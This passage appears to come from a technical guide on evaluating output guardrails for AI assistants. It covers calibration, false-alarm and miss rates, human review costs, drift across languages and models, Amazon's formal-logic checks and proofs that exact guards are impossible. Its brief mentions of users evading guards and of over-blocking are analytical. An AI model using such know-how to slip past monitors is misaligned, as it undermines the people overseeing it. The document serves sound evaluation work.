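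Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, found the same pattern. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general reasoning model, had an F1 of 81.3 on harmful answers, second only to their own guard's 89.0. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe answers, GLM-5.3-Flash caught 48.3% of the harmful ones and their guard caught 93.2%. The comparison used their own benchmark, so the size of the lead needs independent confirmation.

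Scores also need a correction for rarity. If a developer calibrates a guard on a set in which half the answers are faulty, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a fault only in a set like that. Elkan gives a formula for converting the score to a different rate of faults. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a fault in real traffic / odds of a fault in the calibration set)

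A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9. If one real answer in 1,000 is faulty, the real odds are 9 × (1/999) / 1, or about 0.009. The answer has less than a 1% chance of being faulty, which is below the cost rule's threshold of 0.048, so the shop should release it. An answer would need a score of about 0.98 to reach that threshold. The formula assumes that real answers differ from those in the calibration set only in the share that are faulty.

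### Harmless text that sounds dangerous

Many false alarms come from harmless text that contains alarming words. Researchers have built test sets to measure these errors. PHTest includes requests such as how to kill a mosquito. OR-Bench has 80,000 requests that only seem harmful, and the hardest 1,000 form a separate test.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran six guards on both. The table shows the share of harmless requests each guard flagged.

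| Guard | PHTest | OR-Bench, hardest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard, 4B | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard, 1.7B | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 17.8% | 90.5% |

Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison is not independent, because their company, Exstill, built the two Polyglot guards. But their PHTest figures look sound, since Lek and colleagues got the same rates for Llama Guard 4 and the larger Qwen3Guard.

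The rates on OR-Bench are harder to interpret. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged requests there at five times the rate it did on another set of harmless requests, probably because many of OR-Bench's hardest requests are borderline and a guard with a stricter policy flags them. In this test, gpt-oss-safeguard applied the policy that Exstill uses for its own guards, and a different policy might have produced a very different rate.

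A low false-positive rate is not enough to recommend a guard. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2% of PHTest, but its average F1 on sets with harmful text was 36 because it flagged little of the harmful text too.

These items are all users' requests, while an output guardrail checks answers. The answer to the question about mosquitoes may suggest closing the windows and contain no alarming words. However, many guardrails process the request along with the answer, so alarming words in the request can still cause a false alarm.

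Lek and colleagues tested whether the request affects a guard's verdict on the answer. They paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judges the answer should give nearly the same verdict both times. With the unsafe request, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging answers. The test is somewhat artificial, because the same answer may not suit both requests, but it suggests that some guards would block a safe answer to an unsafe request.

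False alarm rates on ordinary traffic can be far lower than on these tests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a figure from Anthropic, whose classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of real use. That is still 500 false alarms per million harmless requests. The classifiers cover only a narrow range of dangerous content, so a guard that also checks for insults and tone would probably raise more false alarms.

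### When does human review reduce the remaining errors?

A developer can accept the guard's high-confidence verdicts and send the low-confidence ones to people. This lowers the error rate among the automatic verdicts only if the guard errs more often when its confidence is low. If confidence were unrelated to errors, sending half of the verdicts to people would leave the other half with the same error rate as before.

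Hu measured the effect by removing the least confident verdicts and counting the errors among the rest.

| Model | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Review helped Qwen most, cutting the error rate among the remaining verdicts by nearly half when a fifth were reviewed. OLMo was often wrong with high confidence. Temperature scaling wouldn't help reviewers catch more of OLMo's errors, because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence. A developer therefore has to check separately whether the confidence scores are accurate as probabilities and whether errors tend to have low scores.

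If a model's confidence predicts its errors poorly, a rule based on costs can send every case to a person. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested models that route support requests to the right team. In seven of the setups that used a prompted language model, a fixed cost rule sent every request to a person. This prevented costly mistakes but made the model unnecessary.

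Review also has to be cheap enough. It is worth sending a verdict to a person only if

chance of an error > cost of a review / cost of an error

If a review costs $3 and an error costs $60, the shop should review any verdict with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, assuming the reviewer is always right.

*LLM Performance Predictors*, by Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), unintentionally shows how much the ratio of review cost to error cost matters. They trained a small model to predict when a moderation model is wrong, using its token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it called a case inconclusive. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. In a test with about 900 verdicts by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong, they report that trusting every verdict would cost $127 and that their method reduced this to $38 with 148 reviews.

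That saving can't be right. If 150 errors cost $127, each error costs about 85 cents and each review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The formula correctly leaves out the cost of errors that reviewers catch, but then also subtracts that cost from the total. Without the double counting, the method costs about $123, hardly less than no review. A simpler rule, which sent 331 verdicts to people based on the model's token probabilities, would cost about $219.

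Their method was good at finding errors, since about two thirds of the verdicts it sent to people for review were wrong. But at their prices, a review saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The same predictions would save much more money in an application where an error costs 20 times as much as a review.

Their design also separates two kinds of inconclusive case, which is useful whatever the prices. The moderation model can label a case inconclusive because it lacks evidence or because the policy doesn't cover the case. A senior reviewer can decide the cases that lack evidence, while those the policy doesn't cover show the developer which rule to clarify, which may prevent similar cases from coming back.

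When a fault is rare, a guardrail may raise too many flags for people to review. If each of the 20,880 flags in the first example took a minute to review, the work would take 348 hours. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes having a language model filter the queue before people review it when most of the items are harmless. The model must keep nearly all of the harmful items and remove most of the rest. If it kept 95% of the 900 toxic answers and removed 90% of the false alarms, people would have 2,853 flags to review, which would take about 48 hours. About 30% of those flags would be correct.

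### Building a test set from real traffic

Public tests can't supply the numbers for the cost rule because their rate of faults is artificial and their labels may follow different rules from the developer's. When Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check the labels in public test sets against the researchers' own policy, both models judged that the label contradicted the policy for 16.2% of the answers. Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to start from the default threshold of 0.5 and choose their own thresholds using a labeled sample of their conversations.

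A shop could build such a sample as follows:

1. Write the policy first, with examples near the boundary, and have at least two people label each answer without seeing the guard's score. Record disagreements instead of forcing a majority label.
2. Label about 2,000 answers chosen at random. These give the false alarm rate and a rough rate for common faults.
3. Label several hundred of the answers that the guard flags, and about 1,000 of those that score just below the threshold.
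4. Add faulty answers from customers' complaints, staff reports and a different kind of detector.
5. Add harmless answers that sound dangerous, such as advice on killing bacteria in a kettle, and report the results on them separately.
6. Divide the set in two, keeping each conversation in one half. Fit the temperature and choose the threshold on the first half, then measure the errors on the second.

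The random sample measures false alarms well because acceptable answers are common. If the guard flags 2% of about 2,000 acceptable answers, the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%. That range includes 1.8%, the rate at which the guard in the first example becomes worth using, so a shop in that position would need to label more answers before deciding.

Misses of a rare fault are much harder to count. In the first example, the guard passes 979,120 answers, of which only 100 are toxic. A shop could label 3,000 of these at random and find no toxic ones, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or almost 1,000 misses. Sampling where misses are likely is more efficient. If the shop labels a random 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring passed answers and finds 4 toxic ones, those 20,000 probably contain about 80.

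This method still can't find toxic answers with very low scores, so the fourth step adds answers found through complaints and a second detector. These answers show what kinds of fault the guard misses, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows what share of all faults they represent. The shop also has to weight each group by its real size before calculating any overall rate, or the added faults would make toxic answers look far more common than they are.

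A language model can help with the labeling, but people should check a sample of its labels. Ovalle and colleagues used several models together to label their training data, and the labels matched the majority view of three people on only 83% of the answers. A shop that measured its guard against such labels could mistake errors in the labels for errors by the guard.

The shop may also have too few examples of faults to choose a threshold by trial and error. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, when a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review, a threshold fitted to labeled data depended on a handful of errors. For one model, the average cost per item on new data was equal to 0.90 reviews with that threshold and 0.59 with the threshold from the cost rule. When the costs are that unequal, the shop should calibrate the scores and use the rule. It should then check the scores near the threshold,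 because calibrating with a single temperature doesn't always correct the most extreme scores.

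## Do guardrails stay accurate when the language, context or model changes?

A labeled sample of real traffic shows how often a guard errs on one assistant's answers at one time. Even if every guest means well, the guard's error rates can change when the hotel starts giving it retrieved pages along with each reply, opens the assistant to guests who write in Hindi, or moves to a newer model. People who try to evade guards also raise the miss rate above benchmark figures.

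### When the guard also reads retrieved documents

A developer may pass the assistant's whole prompt to the guard, including any retrieved documents. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether the extra text changes verdicts:

1. They took 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections and retrieved five related Wikipedia passages for each.
2. Eight language models answered the requests with the passages in the prompt, which produced 54,179 answers.
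3. Five guards judged each answer twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and the passages. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's general gpt-oss models with a moderation prompt.

The answer was the same both times and the passages were harmless, so the verdict should not have changed. On average, it flipped for 8.4% of answers. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15%, and the smaller gpt-oss model was the least stable.

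Some flips correct mistakes. The researchers labeled 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. If that share holds for all the flips, the passages made the verdict wrong on about 5.4% of answers and corrected it on about 3%, a net loss of 2.4 points of accuracy. The share that went from right to wrong was 80% for Llama Guard 4 but 33% for Llama Guard 3, so the passages may have made Llama Guard 3 more accurate. These two shares are based on only 30 labeled flips per guard.

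A single passage was enough to cause most of the changed verdicts. The smaller gpt-oss model changed its verdict on 12.4% of answers with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For four of the five guards, random passages changed slightly fewer verdicts than relevant ones did.

She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved text lowered the flip rate slightly for all five. More reasoning lowered it by about 1.5 points for the larger gpt-oss model, but the smaller one ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

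A simpler remedy is to give the documents only to the checks that need them. The hotel's grounding verifier needs the web pages, but its toxicity guard usually needs only the guest's message and the reply. If the reply quotes something offensive, such as an angry review, the guard also needs the source so that it can recognize the quotation.

### Accuracy in other languages

Filters make different errors on different dialects of English and on different languages. PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set, has the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, a multilingual version of Lenin and colleagues' streaming guard, averaged an F1 of 83.1 on the answers in these conversations. The best of the other guards scored on the same labels, a Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 78.1.

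The average hides a wide spread for HaloGuard.

| Language | F1 | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.1 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 85.5 | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 83.1 | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 82.7 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 73.9 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 64.2 | 12.8% | 22.2% |

Spanish had the highest score, at 88.4. In Hindi, the guard missed nearly five times as many harmful answers as in English. About 55% of its Hindi flags were correct, compared with 80% in English.

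HaloGuard might not keep its five-point lead in an independent test. When trained only on an existing multilingual collection, it averaged 64.9, lower than 11 of the 17 guards it was compared with. It gained the other 18 points from extra training data, which the researchers based on its mistakes on the same test, PolyGuardPrompts. On a slightly different version of the test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.0. HaloGuard also treats rudeness as safe, so none of its scores measure how well it would catch an insult in Hindi.

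In the test by Wu and colleagues, 17 of 18 guards scored higher on Chinese answers than on English ones. But the researchers sampled the requests in each language separately, so the Chinese set may just have been easier.

If a guard follows a written policy, the language of the policy matters too. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for an assistant's response. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced versions in ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores, including those for DynaGuard, another guard that accepts a developer's own policy.

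| Guard | All in English | African language, English policy | African language for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard for Swahili conversations would probably get better results by leaving the policy in English, while DynaGuard did better with a translated one. Bad translations may explain some of the decline. The policies were translated much worse than the conversations, with an average quality score of 43 out of 100 for Igbo policies and 92 for Igbo conversations. The researchers discarded pairs if either part scored below 70, but native speakers checked samples in only four languages.

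### What translated training data leaves out

Translating training data is an easy way to train a multilingual guard. For example, *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity, translates its training data into 13 widely used ones and relies on the similarities to cover the rest. Translation makes sense for harms that are much the same everywhere, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Training a guard on data translated from English works less well for insults, because the data contains only the insults that English speakers use. In Hindi, calling someone an owl ("ullu") means calling them a fool, but English texts mention owls mainly as birds. In the translated data, "ullu" would therefore appear almost entirely in harmless sentences.

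Politeness has the same problem. Hindi has three words for "you", and the most informal, "tu", can be insulting when a hotel uses it to a guest. English has only one, so a program translating labelled English examples into Hindi has to choose among the three. The translated example keeps its English label whichever word the program picks, so the guard can't learn from it that the choice matters. Translating the assistant's Hindi replies into English before checking them wouldn't help, because all three words would become "you".

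Abdullahi and colleagues criticize direct translation of English datasets and use local experts' questions to make their test more relevant. But they still translated the conversations from English, so the test covers local subjects better than local insults. The hotel would need native speakers to write and label a few hundred polite and rude replies in each language, and it should choose a separate threshold for each.

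### When a new model writes the answers

Replacing the main model changes the text the guard has to judge. The clearest evidence comes from judges of math answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a problem, some using answers from older, weaker models and others using answers from newer, stronger ones. A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer both when that answer came first and when it came second.

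The best judge trained on older models' answers scored 71.4% on older models' answers and 65.2% on newer models' answers. The same judge trained on newer models' answers scored 71.1% on them, so most of the decline came from outdated training rather than harder answers. The retrained judge scored 68.5% on the older models' answers, only 2.9 points lower than the original judge.

The researchers also trained an old judge further on newer answers and concluded that this largely removes the advantage of starting again. But in their detailed scores for one version of the largest judge, further training raised the score on newer answers only from 65.4% to 66.1%, while starting again raised it to 69.7%.

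A toxicity guard might lose less than these judges. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the best judge's score fell by only one point. But a guard's stability does depend on which model wrote the answer. In the study by She and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 was most stable on answers from Google's Gemma, while the smaller gpt-oss model was least stable on them. Rankings of fact detectors can also reverse between models.

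A new model may also produce a new kind of text. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some applications show it to users. Wu and colleagues found that 14 of 18 guards were less accurate on this reasoning than on final answers. F1 fell from 83.6 to 75.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and from 69.9 to 59.6 for WildGuard. If guests don't need to see the reasoning, the hotel can hide it and avoid the problem.

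### When the policy changes

A guard that accepts a written policy should follow any change to it immediately. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a text broke, which made "safe" the right verdict. DynaGuard gave that verdict in only 36% of cases, even though its developers trained it to follow custom policies. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, was right in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Its lead may partly reflect leniency, because it caught few violations under the full policy.

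If the hotel drops its rule against recommending other hotels, a guard like DynaGuard may therefore keep blocking those recommendations. The order of the rules can matter too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

Evidence is mixed on how well guards handle categories missing from their training. *PolicyMem* (2026) left one list of rules at a time out of a guard's training and tested the guard on that list. The average AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.930. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left out four topics when training a guard for users' requests, and accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%.

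These guards probably worked because many of the missing categories resembled ones in their training data. A rule specific to one business may not resemble anything in that data. Li and colleagues also tested guards on records of AI agents using websites, with rules specific to that work. ShieldGemma had an F1 of 34.7 and Llama Guard 3 had 59.5, compared with 87.8 for GPT-4o. GuardReasoner also has built-in categories but scored 77.6, so such guards don't always fail.

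Guardrails can also miss many harmful answers on specialist subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guards on financial, medical and legal text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless answers, one version of the guard model Aegis caught 34.0% of the harmful answers overall and 18.1% of the medical ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless answers, it caught 69.4% of the harmful answers overall.

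### How to detect a drop in accuracy

A regression test reruns a fixed set of examples after every change and compares the new verdicts with the old ones. If the hotel changes the guard, its policy or the documents it receives, the test should reuse the same answers. If the hotel changes the main model, it should keep the questions but collect new answers, because the old ones don't test how the guard handles the new model's writing. For policy changes, the set should include answers that each break only one rule, so the hotel can test them with and without that rule.

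When the answers stay the same, people need to label only those whose verdicts flipped. Suppose the hotel reruns the guard on 1,000 answers and 84 verdicts flip, matching the average rate in the study of retrieved documents. If 54 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the guard now makes 24 more errors. If flips in both directions were equally likely, the standard error of that difference would be √84, or about 9, so the decline is probably real.

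The hotel should also run the test when it has changed nothing itself, because a guard's provider can update it without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes AI Watchman, a 2025 study that tracked models' refusals and detected unannounced policy changes. Rerunning the test weekly would detect such changes in a rented guard.

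Users' messages also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older prompts with models trained on current ones. The older the prompts, the more often the models trained on them lost. The study tested models that answer prompts, but guards also learn from past text, so a fixed test set gradually becomes less like the text a guard has to judge.

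Between tests, the easiest signal to track is the number of answers flagged each day. It can show a rise in false alarms, but hardly ever a rise in misses. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 answers a day, 10 of them toxic, and the guard catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 209 answers a day, with a standard error of about 14. If the false alarm rate doubles, the count rises to about 409. If the miss rate doubles, the count falls to about 208, a change too small to notice given the standard error.

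To detect misses, the hotel can send the guard the same 200 toxic answers every day without showing them to guests. At a 10% miss rate, the guard should catch about 180. If it normally gives the same result for the same text, even a fall to 170 means the guard has changed. This check can't detect a change in the assistant's answers, such as subtler insults from a new model. To detect those, the hotel has to label a new sample of real traffic regularly.

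The hotel should also count flags separately for each language. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 answers are in Hindi and their false alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%. That adds 24 flags to the daily total, which could look like ordinary variation, but the Hindi count would rise from about 6 to 30. Rerunning the regression test on the old Hindi answers would show whether the guard had changed or the new answers were different.

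## Can a guardrail guarantee a correct verdict?

Most of the checks described earlier estimate whether an answer breaks a rule. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its guardrail service, instead use formal logic to prove whether an answer follows from a company's written rules. They are the strongest practical attempt so far to guarantee a correct verdict.

### How written rules become a proof

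*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a system with two parts. In the first part, which runs before the assistant goes live, a language model works through the company's document one passage at a time and writes each rule as a formula. It also defines the variables and describes each one in ordinary English. Employees can then review the formulas as if-then sentences. Fixed templates produce these sentences, so no language model can misstate the formulas.

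Suppose the shop's page has the rule "Unopened goods can be returned within 30 days". The formula might be:

(unopened and days ≤ 30) → can return

The arrow means "if … then". "Unopened" and "can return" are each true or false, and "days" is the number of days since the purchase.

The second part checks each answer. Suppose a customer asks about an unopened kettle, and the assistant replies, "You can return it after 35 days."

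1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into the shop's variables. The premises are that the kettle is unopened and that days = 35. The claim is that the customer can return it.
2. A program compares the translations. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three mean the same thing.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, searches for a case in which the rules, the premises and the claim all hold. It also searches for one in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false.

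The rules prove the claim if it is true in every case, contradict it if it is false in every case, and leave it undetermined if it is true in some cases and false in others.

The answer about the kettle is undetermined. Since 35 is more than 30, the formula's condition is false, and the formula allows either outcome. But most readers would take the shop's rule to mean that customers can return goods only within 30 days. That reading reverses the arrow:

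can return → (unopened and days ≤ 30)

The customer could return the kettle only if "days" were 30 or less, which conflicts with the premise, so the rule now contradicts the answer.

| Answer about an unopened kettle | "If" | "Only if" | Both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return it after 20 days | Proved | Undetermined | Proved |
| You can return it after 35 days | Undetermined | Contradicted | Contradicted |
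| You can't return it after 35 days | Undetermined | Proved | Proved |

The shop probably needs both formulas. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends the if-then form for every conditional rule, but a shop that wrote only the first formula would never get a firm verdict on late returns. If the shop's managers sometimes accept late returns, however, the "if" reading is right, and the "only if" reading would reject true answers. Logic can't determine which reading the shop meant, so the proof is reliable only if the rule was translated correctly.

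The translation of the answer can also contain errors, even though the solver's step is mathematically sound, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. Suppose the customer writes "five weeks" and the variable's description doesn't mention that the unit is days. The models might record days = 5, and the solver would then prove that the customer can return the kettle. AWS warns of a similar mistake, in which two years of employment become 2 months instead of 24.

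A proof also covers only what the variables can express. In one of AWS's examples, a student with a fake doctor's note claims the right to hand in homework late. The system might approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is fake. If the assistant added that return postage is free and no variable covers postage, the system could still prove the rest of the reply. The system lists the parts it couldn't translate, so the application should check that list before releasing an answer.

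When the translation is right, the solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that covers entry to a park in the low season, and the assistant says no. With the usual senior discount and tax, entry costs $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using them reduces the senior discount but lowers the total to $35.34, which the senior can afford. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older models, accepted the assistant's answer.

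### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) also promises "provable assurance", but it doesn't define the accuracy in its title. An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, report a soundness above 99% and do define it:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

The researchers tested the system on 563 answers to questions about documents, using formulas that nobody had corrected by hand. Of these, 377 answers were correct. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. The system checked every answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

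The guardrail approved wrong answers 10 times, for a soundness of 99.4%. But it failed to confirm the answer in 962 of the 1,131 decisions (85%) where it was correct, so its overall accuracy was only 42%.

A system could score 100% on soundness by approving nothing, so the researchers also report how many correct answers the tested system confirms. Soundness also differs from the chance that an approved answer is right. Of the system's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. A real assistant would probably make fewer mistakes than the test set contains. If 5% of its answers were wrong and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 99.4% of approvals would be right.

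The system passes 99% only when it compares several translations.

| Translations | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three, at least two agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% |
| Three, all agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |

Much of this gain comes from approving fewer answers. If the system had used one translation and discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 would have been wrong, and soundness would still have reached 99.2%. Three LLM judges that all had to agree, with no solver, approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones, which is close to the result with one translation.

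Correcting the formulas by hand may help more. An and colleagues tested an airline's refund policy before and after people spent several hours correcting its formulas. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and approvals of wrong answers fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. Only about a third of the test answers were new to the people who corrected the formulas.

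One fault they found involved an exception in the airline's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage allows refunds for those the airline refused to board. The system had turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other whenever such a passenger asked. Another fault was in the policy itself, which didn't make clear whether passengers who faced a five-hour delay but traveled anyway could claim a refund, a question only the airline could settle.

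In June 2026, Amazon added tools that reduce the manual work of improving the formulas, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). Speed is still a problem. An and colleagues report an average of 5 to 15 seconds per check. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks support only US English and can't run while an answer is streaming because they need the complete answer.

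### Testing a translation by reversing it

A developer usually has no correct formula to compare a new one with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe a test that doesn't need one:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, a model that sees only the formula translates it back into English.
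3. In a third call, a model translates that English into a new formula.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

A test of this method used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the subject. When a rule failed, a model identified the step that had gone wrong and redid it, up to three times. This raised the pass rates to between 79% and 86%. When Claude found the faults in GPT's translations, the pass rates reached 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

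Passing the test doesn't prove that a formula is right. A small entailment model compared the original rules with the English versions from the second step, and about 16% of the rules that passed seemed to have changed meaning. One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without seeing the test results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the rule, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. With so few formulas, this difference could easily be due to chance. The result also suggests that many failures come from the later steps rather than the first formula.

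The shop's rule could pass this test with the wrong meaning. If the first call produces only the "if" formula, the second might produce "Customers can return unopened goods if no more than 30 days have passed", and the third would produce the "if" formula again. The two formulas match, although the shop meant "only if". Amazon's comparison of three translations has the same weakness, because all three models can misread a sentence in the same way. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also points out that translating back and forth is not always a reliable test of the first translation.

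### When no guard can be free of errors

Even perfect translation would not make every policy enforceable. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and assume that the model could produce any text, given the right prompt and random choices. They prove that, under these assumptions, a guard that never errs exists exactly when an algorithm can decide the policy. Such an algorithm must always finish and correctly sort every text as forbidden or permitted.

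One half of the proof is easy, because if such an algorithm exists, the guard can simply run it.

For the other half, suppose someone has a guard that never errs and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. They can try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. They then give the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict answers the question. The search and the guard together make an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, the guard can't exist either.

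When no algorithm can decide the policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only 50, a programmer could add a list of those texts with the right verdicts, and the corrected guard would never err, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number. A guard that stops every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

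A guardrail can easily guarantee a correct verdict on whether a text contains a banned word, because a program can search any text for each word on the list and then stop. The guarantee covers only the words on the list. If the list includes "idiot" but not "id1ot", the guardrail is correct to let "id1ot" through.

Even in arithmetic, no guardrail can block every false statement while allowing every true one, if the statements can be about all whole numbers at once. An algorithm that could do this could also go through the statements in order and list exactly the true ones, which Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows is impossible. But if the statements involve only addition and not multiplication, an algorithm can decide them all.

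The shop's 30-day rule is simple enough for a solver to decide, but AWS warns that its checks may time out on rules with exponents or irrational numbers.

### What the theorem does not rule out

A guard can be wrong about infinitely many answers and still make errors extremely rarely. For any assistant, some finite set of answers accounts for at least 99.99% of what it will write. A guard could store the right verdict for each answer in that set and block everything else. It would never release a forbidden answer, and it would block a permitted one less than once in 10,000 answers. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for every policy, including the one about arithmetic. The right verdicts are hard to find, because for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can supply them for every set of answers.

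Real assistants also limit the length of their answers, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption. A length limit makes the number of possible answers finite, and a table with the right verdict for each would be an exact guard. Nobody could build that table, because 26 letters and a space alone allow about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters. A shorter program might give the same verdicts, but for an undecidable policy no general method can produce such a program for every length limit.

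Low average error is less reassuring when some users are trying to get forbidden answers. Amer and colleagues give a minimum for the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ share of uses that are attacks × share of attacks that succeed × smallest loss from a success

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1,000, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use, or $50,000 over a million uses. Handling ordinary answers well does not reduce this loss. The researchers therefore recommend that a requirement about meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate, the expected kind of use and the expected attacker, instead of demanding that the system never make a mistake.

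The theorem can't be applied to tone until someone defines exactly which texts are forbidden. "Be friendly but professional" doesn't define a set of texts, so it is neither decidable nor undecidable. Whether an exact guard can exist then depends on the definition. If the hotel forbids sentences of more than 25 words, a program can decide that. If it forbids any reply that a particular version of a tone classifier scores above 0.8, the classifier itself is an exact guard, but only because the hotel has made the classifier's mistakes part of its policy.

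Some rules about tone and bias don't fit the theorem's definition of a policy. "No worries!" is a good reply to thanks but a bad one to news of a death, so the forbidden set would have to contain whole conversations instead of replies. Unequal treatment shows only when texts are compared. Amer and colleagues prove a result about messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but only for an imaginary recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

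Amazon's checks are also unsuited to judging tone. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells developers to avoid vague language and subjective criteria in the source document, which rules out most of a style guide.

### Is it safer to block more?

Amer and colleagues argue that a guardrail that can't be exact can also cause harm by blocking every doubtful answer, because a blocked answer may contain a warning, a remedy or a reason to change the policy. Suppose the shop's assistant drafts a warning that a kettle's handle can come loose, and the guardrail blocks it because no page on the shop's website confirms it. The customer may then be scalded, while the shop will record only that the guardrail stopped an unsupported claim.

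Users can't judge this loss because they don't see the withheld answers, even if the company tells them that it filters. The company may not notice the loss either, since the blocked answers may be the ones that would have exposed a bad rule. Amer and colleagues therefore want people to be able to contest refusals as well as released answers.

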